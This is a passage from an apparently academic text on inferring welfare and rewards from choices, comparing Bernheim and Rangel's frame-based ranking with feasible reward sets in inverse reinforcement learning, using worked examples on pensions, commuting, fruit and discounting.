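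Across the models, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov found a reasonably robust case for two nearly opposite default contribution rates, zero and the highest rate that the employer matches. The employer still has to decide which circumstances apply to his staff, because P* doesn't determine that.

### When the bounds are too wide to use

The interval is far wider for people whose plans change with time. In the standard model of present focus, a person multiplies the value of anything in the future by a fixed fraction, on top of ordinary discounting. For example, on Monday she prefers to start a diet on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she prefers to wait until Wednesday. Bernheim and Rangel treat the order and timing of her decisions as the frame, because she can reach the same outcome by committing at the start or by deciding again each day.

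They show that, if the domain contains every possible sequence of decisions, one plan ranks above another only if it comes out ahead when the analyst applies the fraction to it again each day but applies it to the other plan only once. The test is this severe because some sequences let the person reconsider every day, and the bias can build up each time.

Suppose the fraction is 0.95 per day, and ignore ordinary discounting. She can have an enjoyment worth 100 today or a benefit worth B later. Taking the enjoyment ranks above waiting only if 100 is more than 0.95B, so B must be below about 105. Waiting ranks above the enjoyment only if B is large enough to be worth more than 100 after losing 5% for every day of delay:

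| Delay | P* is silent if B lies between |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 105 and 167 |
| 30 days | 105 and 466 |
| 1 year | 105 and about 13.5 billion |

Over a year, P* can rank almost no options even if the bias is a mild 5%. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with short periods and a noticeable bias, the ranking may be useful only over short horizons. It could guide a decision about brief procrastination, but hardly one about retirement. To rank more options, the analyst would have to restrict the domain.

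### Weighing the frames against each other

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argue that P* is uninformative for a wide range of policy problems and propose another way to choose a policy. They assume that a person's choices are consistent within each frame and reveal her true preference in one of them, but that the planner doesn't know which. The planner can then weigh a gain in one frame against a loss in another, as a government weighs gains and losses across citizens.

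Suppose the alternative to the price rise is a flat charge of 10.5. The price rise costs her between 8 and 12, so P* doesn't rank the two policies. A planner who gives equal weight to d = 0.8 and d = 1.2 puts the average cost of the price rise at 10 and prefers it to the flat charge. But he may dislike policies whose effects vary across frames. Naik and Reck show that such a planner acts roughly as if he added a penalty proportional to the variance across frames. The variance here is 4, so a penalty of a quarter of the variance raises the cost of the price rise from 10 to 11, and he chooses the flat charge. A planner who can't settle on any weights may look only at the worst frame, where the price rise costs 12, and he also chooses the flat charge.

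Naik and Reck give conditions under which a planner of this last kind needs only the pessimistic end of the interval. More money must make the person better off in every frame, and money must be able to offset any change. There must also be some starting situation in which she is equally well off, and values extra money equally, in every frame. In the price example, extra money adds the same amount to utility whatever d is. But no choice could show whether she starts out equally well off in each frame, because adding a constant to her utility in one frame would leave all her choices the same.

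Defaults illustrate what this kind of robustness can achieve. Suppose an employee's best contribution rate is 6%, and she behaves as if leaving a default costs her $300. From a default of 4% she would gain only $100 by moving to 6%, so she stays. From a default of 0% she would gain $500, so she moves. If the $300 is an illusion, 0% is the better of these two defaults, because she ends up at 6% and loses nothing. If the $300 is real effort and worry, 4% is better, because it costs her $100 instead of $300. A default of 6% costs her nothing in either case. In Naik and Reck's model, too, the robust default is the rate an employee would choose if she didn't care about the costs of opting out. An extreme default can look attractive if inertia is a bias, but it isn't robust. When employees' best rates differ, though, no single default can suit everyone in this way.

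Their approach also applies to present focus. A planner who gives equal weight to the person's preferences at each moment ends up using ordinary discounting, whether or not he regards present focus as a bias. This replaces a range running into the billions with a single number, but that number depends on the planner's choice of equal weights.

A person may not have a single true value for an object. Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that economists model people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy. If she is right, a range of $3 to $5 may fully describe what the object is worth to someone, and a planner who weights the frames to get $4 has given that person a precise value they don't hold. Naik and Reck need a true preference to exist and at least one frame to reveal it. If a person overlooks the same good option in every frame, none of her choices will show that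 she prefers it. If the true d in the price example is 1.5, the price rise costs her 15, which is more than the planner's worst case of 12.

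## The set of rewards that fit observed behaviour

An observer who infers rewards without guessing has to keep every reward that fits the observed behaviour. This was easy in the office example, because the woman had only one alternative to going to work, so the observer learned a single inequality. With a thousand situations and five actions in each, there are 5^1000 ways to pick one action per situation, far too many to compare with the observed policy one at a time.

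### One inequality for each action not taken

It is enough to check single deviations. Take any reward R, and write V(s) for the total discounted reward that the observed policy earns from situation s onwards. If the person takes action a once and then returns to her policy, she earns

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The advantage of the action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is what she gains by deviating once. The observed policy is optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage in any situation. If one did, she could do better by taking it. If none does, no series of deviations gains her anything either, because she could undo them one at a time, starting with the last, without ever becoming worse off.

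In the office example, with γ = 0.9, going to work earns R(go) + 9R(work) in total. Staying for one day and going the next earns R(stay) plus 0.9 times that amount. The advantage of staying is therefore R(stay) − 0.1R(go) − 0.9R(work), which is zero or less exactly when the inequality from the first section holds.

V is a weighted sum of rewards, so each of these conditions is a linear inequality whose coefficients depend only on the policy, the transition probabilities and γ. With a thousand situations, five actions in each and one of them taken, the observer needs 4,000 inequalities. Ng and Russell described the set this way in 2000. Finding a reward that satisfies the inequalities is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when there are many inequalities. A policy's score is also a weighted sum of rewards. If the observer limits rewards to a range such as −1 to 1, he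 can therefore use a linear program to subtract one policy's score from another's and find the smallest result over the whole set. If that result is zero or more, every reward that fits rates the first policy at least as highly as the one whose score was subtracted.

### What stays free

Each inequality compares a weighted sum of rewards with zero. If a reward function satisfies all the inequalities, so does any positive multiple of it, and so does the sum of any two reward functions that satisfy them. The set of reward functions that satisfy them is therefore a convex cone. In the office example, this cone is half of a three-dimensional space, with one dimension for each of the three rewards.

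Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a more explicit description, which Metelli and other co-authors introduced in 2021. For a person who acts forever and discounts, it says that a reward fits exactly when

$$R(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-L(s,a),$$

where L is zero for actions she takes and zero or more for the others. This works as a recipe. The observer picks any number V for each situation, picks any loss L for each action not taken, and gets a reward that fits. Values of 9 for home and 10 for the office, with a loss of 0.4 for staying, give rewards of 0.5 for staying, 0 for going and 1 for working. These are the first set of rewards in the office example. Values of 5.4 and 6, with a loss of 0.04, give the second set.

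So her behaviour implies only that the losses aren't negative. It doesn't restrict V at all. Changing V while keeping the losses fixed is called potential shaping. It adds reward when the person arrives in a situation and subtracts it when she leaves, so that along any path the changes cancel except for the one at the start. For example, if reaching the office brings a bonus worth 10, the rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1 become 0.5 for staying, 9 for going and 0 for working. Going to work still scores 0.9 and staying still scores 0.5.

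Adding the same number to every reward is a special case of shaping. The set always contains the constant reward, which gives every action the same number, because every policy is optimal under it. If the unanimity ranking puts x above y only when every candidate reward scores x strictly higher, the constant reward rules out every comparison. The observer can instead require x to be at least as good under every reward and better under some, or he can exclude the constant reward by requiring each untaken action to be worse by a fixed margin. But Metelli and colleagues show that with such a margin, an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can leave the set empty if the problem runs for enough steps.

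Shaping does no harm as long as the environment stays the same. But suppose the road closes, and anyone who sets off for work ends up back at home. Under the original rewards, she should stay at home and receive 0.5 a day, but under the shaped rewards she should set off every morning, because setting off gives her a reward of 9 whether or not she arrives. Both sets of rewards fit everything the observer saw before the road closed.

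Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. They let rewards depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. If the new environment's transition probabilities differ at all from those of the environment where the person was observed, the set contains rewards that differ as much as two rewards can in the new environment. A different discount factor has the same effect unless the person's actions don't affect what happens next.

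One remedy is to watch the same person in more than one environment. If she stays at home while the road is closed, staying must be worth at least as much as going, which rules out the shaped rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm that searches for one reward that makes demonstrations from several environments all nearly optimal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose which environments to watch on a limited budget.

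### Three behaviour models, three sets

So far the observer has assumed that the woman chooses perfectly. Suppose instead that he sees her go to work on 90% of the mornings she is at home and stay on the other 10%. Let D be the score of always going minus the score of always staying, so D = 0.1R(go) + 0.9R(work) − R(stay).

If she chooses perfectly, she takes only optimal actions. She takes both, so they must be equally good. Under this model, it matters whether she takes an action but not how often.

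In the Boltzmann model used here, the value of an action is Q\*(s,a), what she would earn by taking the action and choosing perfectly from then on. The ratio of 9 to 1 then gives D = ln 9 / β. Under soft optimality, the model in which she also values random behaviour, the observer can again infer D from how often she stays, but D is slightly higher. Staying at home lets her randomise again tomorrow, so staying must be worse in other respects if she does it on only 10% of mornings.

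| Behaviour model | D |
|---|---|
| Exact optimality | 0 |
| Softmax over optimal action values, β = 1 | 2.20 |
| Soft optimality, randomness weighted at 1 | 2.29 |

The same mornings therefore give three sets of rewards, one for each model. These sets are parallel planes in the space of the three rewards. No reward belongs to more than one of them, so an observer with the wrong model will exclude the true reward. This is sometimes harmless. Under both noisy models, going has a higher reward than staying, so confusing the two would not change the observer's advice here. But an observer who assumes perfect choice would conclude that she doesn't care whether she goes or stays.

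Skalse and Abate show that the pattern holds in general. Under either noisy model with known parameters, the observer learns the reward up to shaping and any change in how it depends on the next situation that keeps its expected value the same. This is enough to rank all policies correctly in the environment where he watched her. Under exact optimality, he learns which policies are best but usually can't tell how the rest compare, including which would be her second choice.

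The extra precision depends on knowing β. If the observer knows only that β is positive, D could be any positive number, and he can narrow the rewards only to almost the same half of the space as when a perfect chooser always goes to work. A wrong positive value of β only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that no other error in the Boltzmann model always preserves the whole ranking.

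### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An observer who can't tell which reward is true may still be able to predict what the person will do after a change. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when economists can do this. In their models, people maximise a payoff that includes random shocks, and the economist knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. With the usual distribution, the choice probabilities are those of soft optimality. If there are A actions and X situations, the model has AX payoffs, but the data give only (A − 1)X independent choice probabilities. That leaves X payoffs free, one for each situation, just as V is free above.

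A prediction is identified if every payoff function that fits the data implies it. The table compares the original and shaped rewards from the office example, which both give D = 0.4 before any change.

| Change | D with rewards 0.5, 0, 1 | D with rewards 0.5, 9, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.3 to staying | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Double every reward | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Halve the reward for going | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| Going leads back home | −0.5 | 8.5 |

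An economist can predict the effects of some changes without knowing which of the payoff functions that fit the observed behaviour is correct. Adding an amount that the economist can state in advance, such as a tuition subsidy in dollars, has the same effect on all of these functions, so the prediction is identified. Removing an action also gives an identified prediction, provided that it doesn't remove situations as well. A subsidy that cuts a cost by some percentage generally doesn't, because the economist would have to know the cost. Predictions also generally aren't identified when one group of people is given the payoffs of another, or when the transition probabilities change.

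Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested how much this matters on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Scott had assumed that some costs of switching land use were zero, because there was little evidence about them. The researchers used land resale prices to estimate those costs and rejected that assumption. Both versions predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, which is an identified prediction. But they predicted changes in opposite directions for a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertiliser.

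These guarantees depend on the assumed distribution of shocks, which lets the economist turn choice frequencies into differences in value. An observer who assumes only that the woman chooses perfectly can't predict the effect of even a known bonus. In the office example, the loss from staying home was 0.4 under the first set of rewards and 0.04 under the second, so with a bonus of 0.2 for staying, she would still go to work under the first but stay home under the second.

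Welfare is also harder to identify than behaviour, as Kalouptsidi and colleagues show. Suppose a change halves every reward and the woman still goes to work. If her rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1, her score falls from 0.9 to 0.45. But subtracting 1 from each reward gives −0.5, −1 and 0, which fit her behaviour equally well, and halving those raises her score from −0.1 to −0.05. The observer can therefore predict that she will go to work but can't tell whether the change makes her better or worse off.

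For cases like these, *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues) computes the smallest and largest values that quantities such as average welfare can take across all the payoffs that fit the observed behaviour. The economist can then add mild assumptions one at a time and see how much each narrows the interval.

### Estimating the set from data

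In practice the observer has to estimate both the policy and where each action leads. Metelli and colleagues measure the error in an estimated set by the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. They consider a problem with S situations, A actions and H steps, in which the observer can sample any action in any situation. To bring the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, every method needs, in the worst case, a number of samples of the order of

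$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta}+S\Big).$$

Sampling each action in each situation the same number of times comes close to this bound. Halving the error requires four times as many samples. With many situations, doubling their number also requires about four times as many samples, and doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many.

Their method works because, without further restrictions, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities causes only a small error in the set. Under common simplifications, a small error in the probabilities can cause a large error in the set. Suppose an observer assumes that rewards depend only on the room, and sees a person take the action that makes one room slightly more likely than another. The observer concludes that the first room is at least as good as the second. If a small estimation error makes the second room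 look more likely, the observer concludes the reverse.

Observers of people usually have only a fixed record of what someone did, perhaps with records of other people in the same environment. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show that if some actions never appear in the records, no amount of data of the same kind determines the feasible set. They instead propose two sets that bound it. The smaller set contains the rewards that fit the behaviour wherever the unseen actions lead, and the larger set contains all rewards that fit for at least one possible result of those actions. The feasible set lies between them, and no tighter bounds can be learned from the data.

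Suppose nobody in the records has ever stayed at home, so the observer doesn't know where staying leads. The woman might remain at home, or a colleague might fetch her the next day. If a colleague fetches her, staying only delays her arrival by a day, so her choice depends only on whether R(stay) or R(go) is larger. The rewards of 0.5 for staying and 0 for going then don't fit, because she would have stayed. They fit if staying leaves her at home, so they belong to the larger set but not to the smaller one.

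With limited data, the estimates of the two sets contain errors of their own. Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that allows for these errors, so that the feasible set still lies between the estimates with high probability, but it needs more data. A cautious value learner should use the larger set, because the smaller one contains only rewards that are sure to fit and may leave out the true reward. However, the rewards in a larger set agree on fewer comparisons.

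When rewards depend on only a few features, a single choice can change the set so much that estimating it becomes impractical when there are many situations. Take a person who orders tea or coffee in each of many cafés, and assume that the reward depends only on the drink. If she orders tea everywhere, tea is at least as good as coffee. If she orders coffee in one café and tea in the rest, the two must be equally good. An observer who has seen her order tea in every café but one can't tell which set is right. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses an example with this structure to prove that estimating the set takes at least as many observations as there are situations, even when rewards and transitions have a simple linear form. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that under such a linear form the set can shrink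 to the zero reward alone.

They respond by replacing membership of the set with a degree of compatibility, measured by the regret of the observed policy under the candidate reward. In their example, a person offered a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another differs only in giving the muffin 0. Neither belongs to the feasible set, because the cake has the highest reward under both. But eating the muffin has a regret of 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second, so the first is far more compatible with the person's choice.

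The observer then accepts every reward whose regret is below a threshold. Because the set is infinite, the algorithm tests one candidate reward at a time. It estimates the best possible score under that reward from data on the environment, subtracts the average score of the demonstrations, and accepts the candidate if the difference is below the threshold. Under the same linear form, the amount of data needed depends on the number of features rather than the number of situations. If the regret estimates are accurate to within ε, raising the threshold by ε ensures that the observer keeps every reward he should, and any reward he wrongly keeps has regret at most 2ε above the original threshold.

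This measure depends on the scale of the reward, a weakness it shares with a suboptimality tolerance. If we divide the second candidate by 100, the cake is worth 0.01 and the muffin and soup are worth nothing. The regret falls to 0.01, the same as for the first candidate, although the reward still ranks the three foods in the same order. Any threshold above zero therefore lets in some nearly constant rewards, whatever order they put the options in. An upper limit on the size of rewards, such as 1, doesn't prevent this, so the observer also needs a rule that stops candidates from being too small.

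### An apple now or a pear later

In a smaller example, a person chooses between an apple now, worth a to her, and a pear later, worth b when she gets it. Waiting has no reward of its own, which rules out reward shaping. She chooses optimally, with a discount factor of 0.9. She takes the pear when it is one step away, so a is at most 0.9b. She takes the apple when the pear is five steps away, so a is at least 0.9⁵b, or about 0.59b. The feasible set is therefore the wedge 0.59b ≤ a ≤ 0.9b in the plane of a and b. Its tip is the constant reward, where both fruits are worth nothing.

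If her discount factor is 0.8 instead, the same two choices put a between 0.33b and 0.8b. The observer has seen nothing new, but his assumption has moved the set. He can now ask what she would do at other delays:

| Delay of the pear | Value now, γ = 0.9 | Value now, γ = 0.8 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | b | b | pear |
| 1 | 0.90b | 0.80b | pear (observed) |
| 2 | 0.81b | 0.64b | open |
| 3 | 0.73b | 0.51b | open |
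| 4 | 0.66b | 0.41b | open |
| 5 | 0.59b | 0.33b | apple (observed) |
| 6 | 0.53b | 0.26b | apple |

The discount factor shifts the set of rewards that fit her behaviour, but it doesn't change which of these choices he can predict. A longer wait always makes the pear less attractive, so he can predict her choice at any delay up to one step or from five steps on. He could do this even if he knew only that the discount factor was between 0 and 1. To learn more, he should watch her choose at a delay of three steps. If she takes the pear, the only choice he still can't predict is at a delay of four, and if she takes the apple, it is at a delay of two.

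The discount factor does matter for other questions. Suppose she can have two apples now, each worth a, or the pear after one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two apples together are worth at least 1.18b and the pear is worth 0.9b, so she takes the apples. With a discount factor of 0.8, the apples could be worth anything from 0.66b to 1.6b and the pear is worth 0.8b, so the observer can't tell which she would take. An observer who assumed 0.9 without good evidence would confidently predict that she takes the apples, but her observed choices alone don't support that prediction.

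Now suppose she takes an apple today over a pear tomorrow, but when choosing five days ahead, she picks the pear on day six over the apple on day five. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first choice requires a to be at least 0.9b. In the second choice, the five extra days multiply both values by 0.59, which leaves the comparison unchanged, so a must be at most 0.9b. The only rewards that fit have a equal to 0.9b, so she must be indifferent in both choices. If she would pay even a cent to get the fruit she picks each time, no reward fits. Changing the discount factor doesn't help, because the five extra days still scale both values equally.

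An observer who uses the Boltzmann model can fit one instance of each choice by treating one of them as a slip. In the best fit, she slightly prefers the apple. Discounting makes the difference in value smaller five days ahead, so a slip there loses less value and is more likely. But if she reverses her choice this way most of the time, the model fails too, because no reward makes both of her choices more likely than their alternatives.

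Reversals like this are common in experiments, and many psychologists and economists explain them with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t days ahead a weight of 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, today's choice requires a to be at least 0.5b. The choice made five days ahead compares a/6 with b/7, so it requires a to be at most 0.86b. Any a between 0.5b and 0.86b therefore fits both choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, recall a proof that discounting by a constant factor is the only kind under which preferences never reverse merely because time passes.

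Skalse and Abate illustrate the difficulty with a gym example. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, one step after another, again with k = 1. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. Even an observer who knows all three rewards may not know whether exercising or going home is the best policy for her, because that depends on when she evaluates it. They also prove that observing people who discount this way generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the correct optimal policy. In the fruit example, every reward between 0.5b and 0.86b makes the apple better when she chooses on the day and the pear better when she chooses in advance, so narrowing the range further would not tell the observer which fruit to give her.

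## How the two methods treat conflicting choices

If someone picks the pear in advance but takes the apple on the day, an observer who assumes constant discounting will find very few reward functions that fit both choices, and often none. Bernheim and Rangel's method leaves the two fruits unranked but keeps the comparisons on which the person's choices agree. We can see why the methods differ by describing both in terms of sets of utility functions.

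### Agreement across frames

Suppose that every menu in the welfare-relevant domain appears with every frame, and that within any one frame f the person's choices maximise some utility function u_f. Bernheim and Rangel prove in their Theorem 3 that P* is then the unanimity ranking over the frames' utility functions:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff u_f(x)>u_f(y)\ \text{ for every frame } f.$$

If x has higher utility than y in every frame, the chooser never chooses y when x is available. If y has at least as much utility as x in some frame, she would be willing to choose y from the menu {x, y} in that frame. The domain includes that situation, so x doesn't rank above y.

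Economists who study self-control often treat a person at different moments as several "selves" and call a change an improvement only if every self gains. Theorem 3 shows when choices alone justify this practice, without assuming that the brain contains several decision makers.

P* can rank too many pairs if some menus never appear with some frames. Suppose the employer in the pension example uses the form about future pensions for every menu, but the small-print form only when all three plans are on offer. On the small-print form the employee prefers plan B to plan A, but she takes plan C, so her choice doesn't reveal that preference. P* then ranks A above B, although the two frames' utility functions rank them in opposite orders.

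The same problem arises when the frame is the date of the decision, because a person can't choose in June what she spent the previous January. If two spending plans differ in January, only a January choice can include both, so P* follows her January ranking. Bernheim and Rangel consider an analyst who accepts only choices in which the person commits to a whole plan at once. They show that, for ordinary budgets, a plan is then unimprovable exactly when it is best by her preferences at the first moment. Her January preferences prevail because no later choice could contradict them, but this is not evidence that she judges better in January.

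### Union and intersection

Let U_f be the set of all utility functions that fit her choices in frame f. If the analyst knows what she would choose from every menu, all the functions in U_f put the options in the same order. By Theorem 3, P* ranks x above y exactly when every function in the union of these sets does. Standard reward inference assumes that one reward function produced all of the behaviour, so the observer keeps only the functions that fit in every frame. He therefore works with the intersection:

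$$\text{P*: agreement over } U_1\cup\dots\cup U_n \qquad \text{Reward inference: agreement over } U_1\cap\dots\cap U_n$$

(A reward function gives every policy a score, so it acts as a utility function over policies.)

The terms "union" and "intersection" switch if we combine rankings instead of sets of functions. Keeping only the comparisons that all the functions in a union agree on means taking the intersection of the frames' rankings. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe this as a common way to model incomplete preferences.

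In the pension example, the employee ranks the plans A, B, C on the first form and B, A, C on the second. No utility function fits both, so the intersection is empty. Every function in the union puts C last, so A and B still rank above C. The empty intersection can't be used to reach even this conclusion, because it is trivially true both that all of its members rank A above C and that they all rank C above A.

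Many methods of reward inference allow ties, since a person who chooses perfectly may take any of several equally good options. If ties are allowed, the intersection still contains the reward functions that value A and B equally and C no higher. The observer would then conclude that she doesn't care whether she saves 12% or 6% of her salary, although she may care a lot each time she fills in a form. P* leaves A and B unranked, which doesn't imply that they are equally good.

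Conflicts that empty the intersection are common. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at varying prices. Only 20 made choices that fit any continuous, increasing utility function exactly. At least 68% of all participants would fit one if the observer allowed for choices that wasted up to a tenth of the budget. This allowance plays the same role as a suboptimality tolerance.

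Changing how the experimenter asks the question can cause far more conflict. Cailloux and Destercke describe a study by Tversky and colleagues in which people compared two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48% chose the full clean-up. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up. If the two groups were alike, at least 36% of people would rank the programmes differently under the two procedures. For those people, no single utility function fits both answers, and P* leaves the pair unranked.

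### What new choices add

When a set contains fewer utility functions, they can all rank more pairs of options the same way. In the table, an observer sees the employee's pension choices one at a time, and ABC means that A is best and C is worst.

| New choice | Orders that fit every choice | Orders that fit all her choices in at least one frame |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, frame 1 | ABC, ACB, CAB | ABC, ACB, CAB |
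| B over C, frame 1 | ABC | ABC |
| B over A, frame 2 | none | ABC, BAC, BCA, CBA |
| A over C, frame 2 | none | ABC, BAC |

An observer who uses the intersection can only lose orders. After one choice he can rank A above B, after two he can rank all three plans, and after three he has no orders left. An observer who uses the union gains orders when he accepts a new frame, but loses them when the chooser makes further choices in a frame he has already accepted. Her last choice lets him rank A and B above C again.

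To construct P*, the analyst must already know the person's choice from every menu in each frame, so each frame contributes only one order. The analyst can then add only new frames, which can remove comparisons from P* but never add any.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that a ranking of this kind is typically coarse and becomes coarser as the data grow. They are right that it becomes coarser, but how much depends on how people behave. In the laboratory and field data that Bouacida and Martin studied, rankings that use no model of error typically left little ambiguity about which option to select from a menu.

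### If one frame is undistorted

P* has a second interpretation, which Bernheim and Rangel don't propose but which follows from the definitions. Suppose a value learner assumes that the person has a true utility function and that at least one frame reveals it, but doesn't know which. The true function must then be in the union. If x P* y, every function in the union puts x above y, so x is better for her. If not, some frame's function puts y at least as high as x, and that frame may be the one that reveals her true utility function. P* therefore contains exactly the comparisons that a cautious learner could make under these assumptions.

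The union is therefore also a feasible set, under a behaviour model in which the person chooses perfectly in at least one frame and may choose in any way in the others. This is why extra data can weaken the ranking. When the learner accepts a third form, it no longer assumes that one of the first two is undistorted, only that one of the three is. If it had good evidence that one of the first two was undistorted, it could ignore the third and keep its comparisons.

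This assumption about rationality is weak because it needs no error rate and allows any number of distorted frames, as long as one frame is undistorted. A single comparison requires even less. If x P* y, the learner needs only one frame in which the chooser ranks those two options correctly, and this can be a different frame for each pair. Naik and Reck's planner also assumes that one unknown frame reveals the truth, but then weighs the frames against each other.

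P* ranks a pair wrongly if the chooser makes the same mistake about it in every frame. In an example from *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012), a shopper prefers product x to product y but never goes beyond the supermarket's first aisle. The supermarket always puts y in that aisle when it is in stock, and puts x there only when y is out of stock, because their boxes are too big to share an aisle. The shopper therefore never buys x when y is in stock, so P* ranks y above x.

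If the analyst had evidence that the shopper never saw the second aisle, Bernheim and Rangel would let him delete the situations in which she misperceived the menu. But x and y are never in the same aisle, so he would have to delete every situation in which both are available. To compare x and y, he would need to observe her in a shop with a different layout or predict what she would buy there.

### When P* is not a unanimity ranking

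Theorem 3 requires the person's choices within each frame to maximise a utility function. Bernheim and Rangel give an example that violates this requirement, in which someone chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}. For these choices, P* ranks a above b and b above c but leaves a and c unranked.

If a person picks a over b, b over c and c over a in every frame, no set of utility functions has that cycle as its unanimity ranking. Unanimity is always transitive, because if every function puts a above b and b above c, every function also puts a above c. Salant and Rubinstein look for conditions under which a transitive relation can account for choices that vary with the frame. Such a relation would have to rank one option above another whenever the person picks it from that pair in every frame, so no transitive relation can account for these choices.

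P* isn't transitive here, which limits how an adviser can use it. If he moves her from c to b and then from b to a, each step is an improvement under P*, but P* doesn't rank a above c. He could add that ranking, but this would overrule her choice of c from {a, c}.

Sets of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that are transitive. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a single function can represent them only in part. For lotteries with finitely many prizes, if preferences satisfy all the usual axioms of expected utility except completeness, some utility function gives one lottery a higher expected value than a second whenever the person prefers the first. But the function also ranks the pairs that she leaves unranked, so nobody can recover her preferences from it.

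Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this in 2004 by using a set of functions, U. The person finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_p[u]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_q[u]\quad\text{for every } u\in U.$$

They proved that such a set exists exactly when her preferences are transitive and continuous, every lottery is at least as good as itself, and independence holds. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change how they compare. The set isn't unique, because adding a weighted average of functions already in U doesn't change the ranking. The average can't rank q higher if none of the functions in it does.

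This result also holds for reward functions, because a policy's score is an average of rewards weighted by its occupancy measure, just as expected utility is an average of utilities weighted by probabilities. The unanimity ranking over any set of rewards is therefore transitive and satisfies independence, so it can't reproduce P* in the example with four menus.

In the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, the person has no ranking of some pairs of options. If one unknown frame reveals her true utility, she does have a ranking of those pairs, and further observation could show what it is.

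The difference matters when a learner forces people to choose. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) discuss the common practice of training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. People usually have to pick one answer and can't say the two are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will appear irrational to the learner, because she may pick at random and later reverse her choice. A learner that assumes a complete utility function would have to treat the reversal as an error, even if she had made none.

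### Stating a model of error

Some economists would rather explain a conflict between choices than leave the options unranked. Rubinstein and Salant express their assumption about how errors arise as a distortion function, which lists the rankings a person might display for each true ranking. The analyst finds the true rankings that could have produced each ranking she displays, then keeps those that could have produced every ranking she displays. The analyst is again taking an intersection, but the allowance for error enlarges each set first.

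In their model of small errors, a person may swap neighbouring options in her true ranking, with each option involved in at most one swap. The results can differ from P* in several ways:

| Rankings she displays | True rankings that fit small errors | What P* ranks |
|---|---|---|
| ABC and BAC | ABC or BAC | A and B above C |
| ABC, BAC and CBA | none | nothing |
| LCR and CRL | CLR | C above R |

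The first row is the pension example without the small-print form. The true rankings that fit the choices agree on exactly the comparisons in P*. The second row adds the small-print form, which refutes the model. The third row is Rubinstein and Salant's example of someone who ranks the parties of the left, centre and right differently on two occasions. Here the model gives a complete ranking, while P* compares only one pair.

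In another of their models, the analyst infers that a person prefers one option to another even though she ranks them the other way round every time. She ranks four options cbad on one occasion and dbac on another, so she puts b above a both times. The analyst assumes that if she reverses two options that are far apart in her true ranking, she also reverses the order of everything between them. Only cabd and dabc are possible true rankings under this assumption, and both put a above b. If her true ranking is cabd, for example, she swapped a and b on the first occasion and reversed the whole ranking on the second.

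To see why b can't be better than a, suppose first that her true ranking has b above a and a above d. When she put d above b on the second occasion, she should also have put a above b, but she kept b above a. Rubinstein and Salant rule out the other rankings with b above a in a similar way. If their model is correct, she ranked a and b wrongly both times, and P* ranks them wrongly too.

Masatlioglu and colleagues instead model attention. They assume that a person chooses her favourite among the options she notices, and that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. Suppose she chooses x from a menu but chooses something else when y is removed. She must have noticed y, so she prefers x to y. They accept a comparison only if it holds for every combination of preferences and attention that fits her choices. They prove that only comparisons of this kind, and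 those that follow from them by transitivity, meet this condition.

In the supermarket, she buys z when all four products are in stock, x when y has sold out, and t when both y and z have sold out. The change from z to x shows that she prefers z to y, and the change from x to t shows that she prefers x to z. She therefore prefers x to y, which is correct, whereas P* gives the opposite ranking.

With other data, the attention model supports fewer comparisons than P*. In the example with four menus, she chooses a when all three options are available but c when b is removed, which implies only that she prefers a to b. She may like c best but overlook it whenever b is present, or like c least but overlook a when only a and c are available. P* also ranks b above c, which is wrong if c is her favourite.

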